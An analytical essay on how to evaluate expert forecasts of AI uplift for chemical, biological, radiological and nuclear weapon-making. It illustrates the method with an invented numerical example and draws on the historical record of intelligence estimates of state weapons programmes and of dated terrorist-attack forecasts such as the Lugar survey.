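# Expert forecasts of AI uplift for weapon-making and how to evaluate them

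## What a forecast of AI uplift predicts

Artificial intelligence (AI) uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Governments and AI developers watch most closely for uplift in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because a system that explains science well to a student may explain it equally well to someone who wants to kill people. No one can measure this uplift directly by giving AI models to would-be attackers and counting the weapons they make, so developers and officials ask experts to estimate it. They use these estimates, along with tests of models and trials with volunteers, to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

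Such an estimate combines judgements about how hard the weapon is to make without AI and how much of that difficulty an AI system removes. Most of the recent evidence about AI concerns biology, particularly viruses.

Specialists use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, compares the usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, which need not involve a human user.

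### Four quantities

Public statements about AI and weapons often combine several predictions. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, anticipates "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio" and potentially "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". Mythos is the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities caused alarm earlier that year. The first prediction is about what a model can do and the second is about someone harming other people, so a forecaster could consider the first nearly certain and give the second a one-in-a-thousand chance. Hausenloy gives no probability for either.

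At least four quantities need separate numbers:

1. the model's score on a test of relevant knowledge or skill;
2. a person's performance on a relevant task when working with the model;
3. the number of people able to make the weapon;
4. the probability, per year, that someone causes mass harm with it.

There is much less evidence for the items further down this list. A developer can rerun a test for every new model, whereas a trial with people may take months. Nobody has counted the people able to make a biological weapon, and estimates of the yearly probability of an event with almost no precedents rely largely on judgement. Forecasters may therefore be tempted to use the test score as a substitute for everything below it.

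Models' scores already differ from human performance on the same questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from one test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology: leading experts averaged 22%, the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%, and novices working with models scored 28%. These results come from separate studies, and the novices may have had older models, so the gap is not exact, but the novices scored far below the best models. Writing an answer also falls short of completing an experiment, which is why *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "real" uplift, observed at the bench, from uplift in knowledge.

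Someone with the skills to make a weapon also needs money, equipment, materials and often colleagues to build it, and must want to use it before it causes mass harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) moves almost directly from skills to harm when it argues that AI assistants could give orders of magnitude more people the required skills, "thereby increasing the risks by orders of magnitude". That follows only if the people who gain these skills want to use such weapons about as often as those who already have them.

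Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers one reason for calm: the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But these facts are also consistent with the opposite view. If long training filters out most people with murderous intentions, AI could give skill to the people whom the training used to stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expresses a similar fear in an essay that Transformer quotes, where he writes of powerful AI in the hands of "malicious (but otherwise average) people". The number of doctorates can't show which view is right, because it counts only people who finished the training.

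### An invented example

Suppose that 20,000 trained people could make a certain weapon, and that ten million untrained people have the time and money to try. (All the numbers here are made up.) An untrained person must get through one planning stage, with a 50% chance of success, and four hands-on stages, with a 10% chance each. The chance of finishing is then 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 0.005%, which adds 500 people to the 20,000. If each of these 20,500 people has a one in ten million chance per year of causing mass harm with the weapon, the chance for the whole world is about 0.205% a year.

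Now a developer releases Model A, which scores 60% on a planning test where earlier models scored 20%. It raises an untrained person's chance of succeeding at the planning stage from 50% to 90% but does not improve their chance at the hands-on work. The chance of finishing rises to 0.009%, the number of people able to finish rises by 400, and the yearly probability of mass harm barely changes.

The next model, Model B, scores 63%, which is barely better. But it is good at coaching people through hands-on work, so an untrained person's chance of finishing rises by about a fifth of a percentage point, to 0.2%. In a trial with 500 people in each group, we would expect one success with the model and none without it, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance. Among ten million untrained people, however, 20,000 would be able to make the weapon with the model's help, as many as the whole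 trained population.

| | Before | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score on the planning test | 20% | 60% | 63% |
| Untrained person's chance of finishing | 0.005% | 0.009% | 0.2% |
| People able to make the weapon | 20,500 | 20,900 | 40,000 |
| Yearly probability of mass harm | 0.205% | 0.209% | 0.4% |

The estimate of intent has the least evidence to support it. If untrained people were ten times as likely as trained people to attack, the yearly probability with Model B would be about 2.2%, compared with 0.22% if they were a tenth as likely. Two forecasters can therefore agree about everything the model does and still differ tenfold about the danger, and neither a test of the model nor a trial with volunteers would narrow that difference.

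### Ratios and percentage points

A rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both rises of five percentage points, but the first doubles the chance of success and the second increases it by a tenth. Whether to use the difference or the ratio depends on what the forecaster wants to calculate. Among 100 people who attempt the task, either rise adds five successes. If the task is one of several steps that must all succeed, the ratio matters, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Doubling the chance at one step doubles the overall chance, however small the chances at the other steps are.

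This bears on a common argument for reassurance. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success, and concludes that the odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of them. Let AI raise three of the seven steps to 90%. The overall chance goes from 0.8% to 4.6%. Olvera is right that this is low, but it is also nearly six times what it was, and for someone who expects a thousand attempts it means 46 successes where there would have been eight. (Both sums assume one try at each step and no link between the steps. In practice people retry, and a person who manages one step is probably better than average at the next.)

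Published results can cause the same confusion. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the experiment, reports accuracy of about 5% without the models and 17% with them. Both descriptions are correct, but the ratio alone doesn't show that the assisted novices still got about five in six answers wrong. Nor would the 12-point difference alone show how little novices could do unaided. Ratios are also erratic when the starting figure is tiny, because one or two lucky participants can double them. When the starting figure is large, the ratio is capped, since a 50% chance can at most double. A usable forecast therefore gives the starting figure along with the change.

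One developer's safety framework sets a threshold at "material uplift" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the developer never specifies how much uplift counts as material. Two evaluators could agree on every fact about a model, including a rise from 5% to 17%, and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

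### Help for novices and help for experts

In this field, a novice is a person with little training in the relevant science. Novice uplift usually means help with a known weapon, where the model closes part of the gap between what novices and specialists can do. Expert uplift means help for people who already have the training and the laboratory, and the concern also covers weapons that nobody has made before.

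Untrained people and organisations that already have the resources call for different forecasts. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report drawing on The Guardian, says attempts by untrained people are likely to centre on existing pathogens and toxins. It adds that experts regard the organisations as the more immediate risk. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says there that, for such organisations, AI amplifies expertise and does not replace it. The two groups may also use different software. A chatbot answers questions in plain language, while the specialised tools that predict or design proteins give output that a beginner can hardly read. Transformer reports, however, that AI agents are expected to operate such tools for the user soon.

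Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, distinguish relative from absolute gains. States and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment. A complete beginner may gain less than someone with basic university training in biology, who, Chan and colleagues suggest, can ask a model more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong.

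A trial with novices therefore cannot show that a model is safe in the hands of a skilled team. Developers have begun to look at novices and skilled teams separately. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a biological sequence design task, and Anthropic called this result "necessary but not sufficient" for CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

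### The forecaster's vocabulary

The baseline is what the comparison group has to work with, usually the internet without an AI model. The same model's uplift depends on which baseline is used. A new model may help much more than a search engine but barely more than last year's free chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many developers' thresholds don't specify whether the human in the comparison already has AI help.

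Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge* (Olvera) compares it to a grandmother's sense of how much salt is a "pinch". The more tacit knowledge a weapon requires, the less a text-based model should help. However, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that novices can learn the basic laboratory part within weeks.

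A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how easily people commit themselves to one without noticing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability to a pandemic by 2100, and also 5% to human extinction by pandemic in that period. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 100% probability of extinction if a pandemic occurs, which few people would give if asked directly. For uplift, the natural questions are how likely mass harm is if models reach a given ability, and how likely it is if they do not. The difference between the answers only roughly measures the effect of AI, since a world with such models would probably also have better vaccines and more automated laboratories.

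Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. A yearly risk of 0.2% means one event in 500 years on average, which is too rare to check directly. Evaluators can instead check how the same forecasters do on nearer questions, such as next year's test scores or the outcome of a trial.

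A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the forecaster's assumptions and evidence. An expert might estimate that novices succeed 1.3 times as often with a model as without it, with a 90% credible interval from 0.8 to 2.2. On that forecast, the model might hinder novices or double their chances. A trial that finds "no significant uplift" often leaves a similarly wide range, so the finding does not mean that the uplift was zero.

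### Why experts disagree now

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). That year, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Being unable to rule out such help is a reason for caution, but it is compatible with a probability of either 2% or 60%.

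Evidence of practical help has not kept pace with the scores. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices either language models or the internet alone for eight weeks of laboratory work, and those with models were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the data are evidence against a large effect, but that a precise figure would need a larger sample. Results in biology also do not show how much models help with other weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which drew on 527 red teams (groups playing the attacker), put uplift below its threshold overall, with radiological weapons slightly above it and biological weapons the least concern.

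The laboratory result may also be becoming outdated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 systems had made consequential mistakes that 2026 systems no longer make. Some failures that seemed to come from poor manual skill had begun with bad advice from the models. The reanalysis suggests that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

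## How estimates of state weapons programmes went wrong

Governments have been estimating how soon other governments could build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons since the 1940s. Historians can now check many of these estimates against what happened, using opened archives, site inspections and defectors' accounts. This record is only partly relevant to AI uplift, because a state has money, staff and decades to work with, and because most of the published estimates concern nuclear weapons. But the analysts had to judge both what a group of people could build and whether they would build it, and they seriously overestimated some programmes and seriously underestimated others.

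### Programmes that outsiders underestimated

In 1946 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and they repeated this forecast in a report circulated in August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later (Yusuf 2009, *Predicting Proliferation*). The most probable date was almost four years late, a large but forgivable error, since a single date picked from a wide range will usually be wrong. The error about the earliest possible date was worse because the analysts had in effect ruled out a test in 1949.

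Others in Washington expected the Soviet bomb to take even longer. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never succeed. The historian Vince Houghton, as summarised by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, argues that the United States had followed the German bomb programme well because Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort, while the later effort against the Soviet Union had no such central direction. That may explain why nobody put the information together. But Groves's own 20-year prediction suggests that putting him in charge again would not have been enough.

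Israel's programme also went further than the CIA expected. In December 1964 its analysts wrote that Israel had "probably decided" against building nuclear weapons. Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967, according to work by the historian Avner Cohen cited in *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary.

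Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts told Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, that Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a nuclear weapon. After the war, international inspectors found a far larger programme than outsiders had suspected, including an enrichment effort that used a method Western specialists considered obsolete. In an August 2002 speech making the case for confronting Iraq again, Cheney said that the country had perhaps been within a year of a weapon before the war. Others who studied the inspectors' findings thought it would have needed longer, but nobody disputes that the analysts had missed most of the programme. Pelopidas's *On Fatalism in Nuclear Proliferation Studies* lists the episode among the main intelligence failures of the nuclear age, along with the first Soviet and Chinese tests and India's 1998 tests.

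Western agencies greatly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, and then expanded its programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western agencies suspected it was cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the US government consulted, found that explanation plausible during the 1980s, and his own team traced the outbreak to a military facility only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the agencies learned its size from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

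We can't score these estimates as we can those for the Soviet bomb, because no one had published a date or a number. The agencies were right that a programme existed but badly wrong about its scale. This kind of error is easy to make in biology, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory from outside.

### Weapons that did not appear

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Two of the eight, China and Israel, had them ten years later. India exploded a device in 1974, South Africa later built a few weapons and dismantled them, and the other four never built any.

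A month after McNamara's memorandum, Kennedy told a press conference that the 1970s might bring a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. (Yusuf reads this as 15 to 25 new ones, but Kennedy seems to have meant the total.) By the end of 1979, six countries had tested a nuclear explosive and Israel had undeclared weapons, for a total of seven. McNamara had also rated each country's motivation to get the bomb, in most cases as low or unclear. Yusuf points out that Kennedy left this out, and that his warning heightened the fears of independent experts.

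In Kennedy's defence, he was describing what might happen if efforts to control nuclear weapons failed. Those efforts then had some success, with a partial test ban later in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and a warning that prompts people to prevent the danger will look like an overestimate afterwards. But a better forecast was possible without the treaties. In June 1963, before either existed, the US intelligence agencies considered much the same list of countries and told the government that there would be no "widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years", although more countries would become able to build them.

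The best-known overestimate preceded the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's formal joint judgement. Most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The agencies were more confident about biological weapons. They judged that Iraq had them, that it was researching and producing them, and that most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before 1991. They also described mobile production plants and gave even odds that the programme included smallpox.

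After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group found no biological weapons or mobile plants. It concluded that Iraq had given up its biological weapons programme in the mid-1990s and had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The claim about mobile plants came largely from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Germany controlled access to him, and American analysts could not properly question him. Analysts who doubted the mobile plants therefore had little to examine except his account, whereas in the dispute over the nuclear programme, engineers could examine imported equipment.

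### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to find out whether the bomb had become easy enough to design that many countries could build one. It asked whether a few capable people in an "Nth country", the forecasters' term for the next country to get the bomb, could design a credible nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The laboratory hired three physicists, two working at a time, who had recently finished their doctorates and had no special knowledge of weapons. They could read only publicly available material. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's specialists worked out the result and gave it to them.

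The project ended in 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's weapon designers judged the resulting design credible. Secrecy about weapon design was therefore a weaker barrier for people with this training than many officials had hoped.

But the physicists never built anything, so they did not have to obtain nuclear material, make parts, keep a workforce together or hide from a foreign intelligence service. They also received the results of their experiments without running them, which spared them the broken equipment and misleading measurements that might have delayed a real team by years. The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't know how much sooner the physicists would have finished with classified documents, or whether less educated people would have finished at all.

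Fissile material was the expensive part of a bomb programme. In an annex to their June 1963 estimate, American analysts put the cost of a minimal programme, able to make two simple weapons a year, at $140 million to $180 million. The National Security Archive converts this to between $670 million and just under $1 billion in 2005 dollars. The Livermore project, which produced only a paper design, cost a few salaries. Biology has no close counterpart to the expense of fissile material, since much of the equipment is cheaper and has ordinary civilian uses. A paper design therefore leaves different obstacles untested in each field, so conclusions about the bomb cannot be applied to pathogens.

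### What the systematic studies counted

The cases above are all famous because someone was badly wrong, so they can't show how often analysts err or in which direction. Alexander Bollfrass, a political scientist who spent years collecting estimates from government archives, argues in Good Authority that inquiries and journalists expose failures and ignore routine competence. Several researchers have tried to assess the wider record, and their results at first seem to contradict one another.

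Yusuf reviewed declassified American estimates and the published work of independent experts from 1945 to 2007. He concludes that forecasts of nuclear proliferation were far too pessimistic, and that the independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies. Forecasters had identified every country that went on to build nuclear weapons as a suspect, but they usually got the timing wrong.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount looked at individual programmes in *Misestimation* (2014). The study covers American analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and finds that the United States overestimated nine of them, according to *Weapons grade*, Koch's profile of Montgomery. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the sample as 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted to build a bomb, and reports that overestimates were much more frequent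 than either underestimates or correct estimates.

Bollfrass reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. By his calculations, British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while estimates by agencies in continental Europe were wrong half the time. He writes that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He calls the 2003 estimate of Iraq "a major exception". The Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*, a summary of his wider research, also describes agencies as more likely to underestimate the risk than to inflate it.

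*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) gives the most transparent count of how often estimates were correct. It splits the American estimates of 1957 to 1966 into individual judgements about whether a country intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller scored a judgement as correct if the analysts had given an event a better than even chance and it happened within the stated period, or if they had given it a lower chance and it did not happen. Close to 80% of the 199 testable judgements were correct. He excluded another 54 because words such as "could" or "might" made them impossible to score.

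The analysts' accuracy improved sharply over time. In the estimates of 1957 and 1958, they were right in about half of their judgements, and most of their errors were predictions of weapons programmes that did not follow. From 1960 to 1966, they were right about 87% of the time. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* also gives the probability attached to each judgement and how often the event occurred, from which we can calculate the following counts.

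| Probability attached to the judgement | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 |
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 |

In the 1950s, the events that analysts treated as certain happened less than half the time. In the 1960s, their probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, except that three events they had ruled out happened. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right in 25 of the 43 judgements from 1957–58, four more than the analysts, according to the appendix's figures. In the 156 later judgements, that person would have been right in only 100, compared with the analysts' 135.

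### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from researchers asking different questions. Most countries never try to build a nuclear weapon, and a forecaster who is wrong about one of them can only have overestimated it. Much of Yusuf's material consists of forecasts of how many nuclear states there will be, which include many of these countries. Once a country has a secret programme, analysts can overestimate or underestimate its progress, and secrecy makes it easier to underestimate. So the same agencies can predict too many nuclear states and still be surprised by a particular test. Pelopidas observes that the agencies missed some programmes and underestimated others while still assuming that nuclear weapons would spread.

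The results also depend on what each study counts. Montgomery and Mount reach one verdict per programme, whereas Bollfrass and Miller count separate estimates, so countries that analysts reviewed often carry more weight. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of Miller's 199 judgements, and the analysts judged both correctly 80% of the time. One period of alarming estimates could be enough to classify a whole programme as overestimated, but in a count of estimates, those from calmer years would outnumber the alarming ones.

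Miller's and Bollfrass's findings differ partly because of timing. The overestimates Miller found are concentrated in 1957 and 1958, just before the years in which Bollfrass reports more underestimates than overestimates.

Then there is coding. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India exploded a device five years and four months later. In his detailed study of India and Argentina, Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, notes that the prediction was correct if one takes it literally, though a minister who relied on it would hardly have felt well served. Sweden raises a different problem. Miller's appendix includes it among seven countries to which American analysts wrongly attributed an intention to acquire nuclear weapons in the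 1950s. But the National Security Archive describes a covert Swedish programme of weapons research in that decade and the next. Whether the analysts were wrong depends on whether research counts as pursuit. (When Miller's appendix replaces one published list of nuclear pursuits with another, the share of correct judgements is 75%.)

Researchers can even read the same document differently. Yusuf writes that the June 1963 estimate repeated McNamara's forecast of eight new nuclear states, while the Archive quotes the sentence from it that rules out widespread proliferation. The analysts discussed eight countries that could build the bomb, but they did not expect most of them to do so.

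These differences do not remove the disagreement between Bollfrass and Montgomery, since both studied how far active programmes had progressed. North Korea shows how unstable some of the verdicts are. In 2010 Montgomery counted it among the overestimates and doubted American claims about a secret uranium-enrichment programme. That November, North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. Some years later, Bollfrass treated North Korea as a typical underestimate. The earlier warnings may still have exaggerated what existed at the time, but later evidence could reverse the verdict on any estimate of a secret programme. The evidence for overestimation is strong for forecasts about intentions in the late 1950s, but for the progress of secret programmes, neither overestimation nor underestimation is established well enough to justify a standard correction.

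### Ability mistaken for intention

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, whom Yusuf quotes, wrote that every country able to build atomic weapons had so far done so. Canada had not, although the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that it had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

Much forecasting at the time followed Healey's logic. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry to identify 12 countries that could produce a few nuclear weapons within five years. It may have been right about all 12, since most were rich industrial states. The mistake was to treat the list as a forecast of who would have the bomb, because only France, China and India, of the 12, ever built one.

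Beaton and Maddox treated a country's ability to build a bomb separately from its intention to do so. For each of ten countries, they gave a date by which it could build one and described its political mood. They predicted that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada would continue to abstain, and were right about Sweden and Canada but wrong about India and Israel. Intentions were still hard to predict, but separating them from capability kept Beaton and Maddox from forecasting ten new nuclear states.

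Bollfrass finds the same weakness in American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. The agencies usually described a country's existing facilities accurately, and they admitted ignorance far more often about a government's intentions than about its facilities. More information on intentions did not reliably help. In 1979 British analysts reported that Argentina was approaching the ability to make nuclear weapons but that they had no evidence it intended to. Bollfrass considers this a fair conclusion, although the analysts did not know that Argentina was building a secret enrichment plant. If they had found the plant, they would have known more about Argentina's abilities but might well have forecast its intentions less accurately.

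Kincade, in a paper for a US Air Force research institute, writes that over the long term, knowledge about nuclear weapons spread while testing and deployment slowed. He gives much of the credit to political decisions inside the countries that could have built weapons. This is a reason not to assume that wider access to knowledge, including through AI, leads to proportionally more weapons. The reason is weaker for individuals and small groups than for states, because they don't face the same restraints. Sweden and Japan had to consider voters and neighbours, and Japan had an American security guarantee, but none of these would restrain a person who already wants to kill strangers.

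### Help from abroad

Analysts also misjudged how much help weapons programmes got from outside. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project sent home information that sped up the Soviet programme, and an estimate based on Soviet industry alone would have missed that help. The US agencies then misread Soviet help to China. In 1957 they believed it had only just begun, and they placed China among the countries least likely to advance quickly. In September 1960 they still thought Soviet weapons assistance might continue, although Moscow had already ended it; naval intelligence dissented, correctly. In 1962 the agencies expected the loss of Soviet aid and technical difficulties to delay a Chinese test by as much as several years beyond 1963, but China tested in October 1964.

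India's 1974 nuclear test depended on foreign help that analysts knew about. Canada had supplied the reactor in which India produced the material for the explosion, under an agreement that limited the reactor's use. American, British and West German analysts assumed that India would not use safeguarded foreign technology for an explosive. They kept this assumption even though Indian officials had openly said that they did not consider a "peaceful" nuclear explosion a breach of their agreements.

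Montgomery's findings suggest that forecasters should not simply raise their estimates of a programme's progress when it receives foreign help. He compares the quality of parts that countries obtain in secret unfavourably with that of used cars, and notes that many countries that tried and failed, such as Libya and Iraq, "had a lot of assistance". Parts arrive without the tacit knowledge needed to use them, and a programme can lose years on equipment that never works. Pakistan, however, built its bomb with the help of imports arranged by A. Q. Khan. British and American intelligence had been watching Khan but still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Both kinds of case fit Bollfrass's finding that agencies judge import-heavy programmes less accurately.

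An AI model is also a source of outside help, and forecasters can make either mistake with it. They can leave it out of the estimate or assume the user could put everything it offers into practice.

### Overcorrection

After several of these failures, the next estimates erred in the opposite direction. Months after the first Soviet nuclear test surprised them in 1949, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* states that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950. Days after the Chinese test of October 1964, the agencies judged it more likely than not that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. India took almost ten years to test a device and longer to make weapons.

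Beaton changed his view after China's test. In 1966 he suggested that eight more countries might become nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985, and that there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. Of the eight, only Pakistan and South Africa ever built nuclear weapons.

Estimates swung again after India's own test. The agencies had given no warning of it, and afterwards they overstated how much India wanted an arsenal. Bollfrass attributes this partly to compensation for the missed test and partly to a habit of extrapolating from the latest event. The next year the CIA named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, two of which eventually built them. In Iraq, the agencies likewise missed a programme before 1991 and then, in 2002, described one that did not exist. Cheney used the earlier miss as an argument in the debate over the 2002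 programme.

A sequence of errors does not prove that one caused the next. Bollfrass cites another explanation for Iraq, that Saddam Hussein deliberately kept others uncertain to deter Iran. Montgomery and Mount mainly blame policy. In their view, estimates tend to follow what the government already wants to do, and warnings about North Korea became more alarming as relations worsened. Yusuf finds no sign in his material that officials altered intelligence to suit policy. The timing doesn't show who is right, because an alarming estimate can also lead to a harsher policy. The two claims could both be partly true, since the mood of a government can influence its analysts without anyone ordering them to change a number.

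Analysts did learn from one failure without overcorrecting. In October 1958 the US Intelligence Board, which reviewed the joint estimates, listed what that year's estimate had lacked, including good sources on French plans. The State Department sent the list to embassies and asked for more reporting. Miller's appendix compares the countries on which the agencies had decided to seek more information with the rest. For the first group, the probability of a correct judgement rose by about 70 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1960s, after allowing for differences such as alliances and recent disputes. For the others it rose by about 14 points, which could be due to chance.

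The appendix also tests other explanations for the improvement. New staff do not account for it, because eight of the 13 members of the board that supervised the estimates in 1957 were still there in both 1958 and 1960, while accuracy rose from 56% to 92%. The first American spy satellites concentrated on China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, whereas the large improvements were in estimates about Japan and US allies in Europe. The analysts did not become vaguer either, since a slightly smaller share of their statements was untestable in the 1960s than before.

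Miller's case for learning is persuasive, but the "before" period consists of only two documents. If both relied on the same wrong assumption, for instance that countries able to build the bomb would probably want it, that assumption would have produced many of the 22 errors, and dropping it would have corrected them together.

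## How estimates of terrorist weapon-making went wrong

Forecasts about terrorists are harder to check than forecasts about states, because few groups have seriously tried to make CBRN weapons and most of those left no archive. But in the decade after the September 2001 attacks, American politicians and security experts published a few predictions for specific dates that have now passed.

### Two forecasts with dates

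In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in security and the spread of weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied. Eight of the questions asked for the probability of an attack within five or ten years.

| Event | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
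|---|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb (an explosive that scatters radioactive material) affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

The ten-year median for a chemical attack is probably a misprint. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, counted the answers in Lugar's bar charts and found that only 35 of 80 were below 20%, so the median must have been at least 20%. The answers also varied widely. For a nuclear attack within ten years, they ranged from 0% (one respondent) to 100% (four respondents).

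Lugar put the combined risk of some such attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He did not explain how he got these figures, and Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them. He warned against simply compounding the separate risks, because they are not independent. Compounding the medians as if they were independent gives 48% and 67%, so the published figures may come from rounding up the results of that calculation, despite his warning.

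Lugar also cautioned that he had not conducted a scientific poll, but most later users ignored this. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey and classed 105 of them as uncritical, although 15 of those raised some doubt before using the numbers. Some users also changed what the figures meant. In the appendix to the same report, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote a 2005 paper that presented the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States. They also list a news item with a headline about a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism.

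Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the table had happened by 2024. That is plainly right for nuclear weapons and dirty bombs, but for chemical weapons it depends on definitions that Lugar did not give. Iraqi insurgents set off truck bombs carrying chlorine until 2007, and some killed more than ten people, mainly through the blast. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, considers them ineffective as chemical weapons. Most judges would agree, but a forecaster who had said 90% could have argued that the bombings counted.

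The second forecast came from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress had set up. WMD, short for weapons of mass destruction, is the usual term for CBRN weapons in American documents. The commission published *World at Risk* in December 2008, and its later progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, repeats the main conclusion that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission told President Obama the same thing in January 2010 and thought a biological weapon was the more likely kind (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010).

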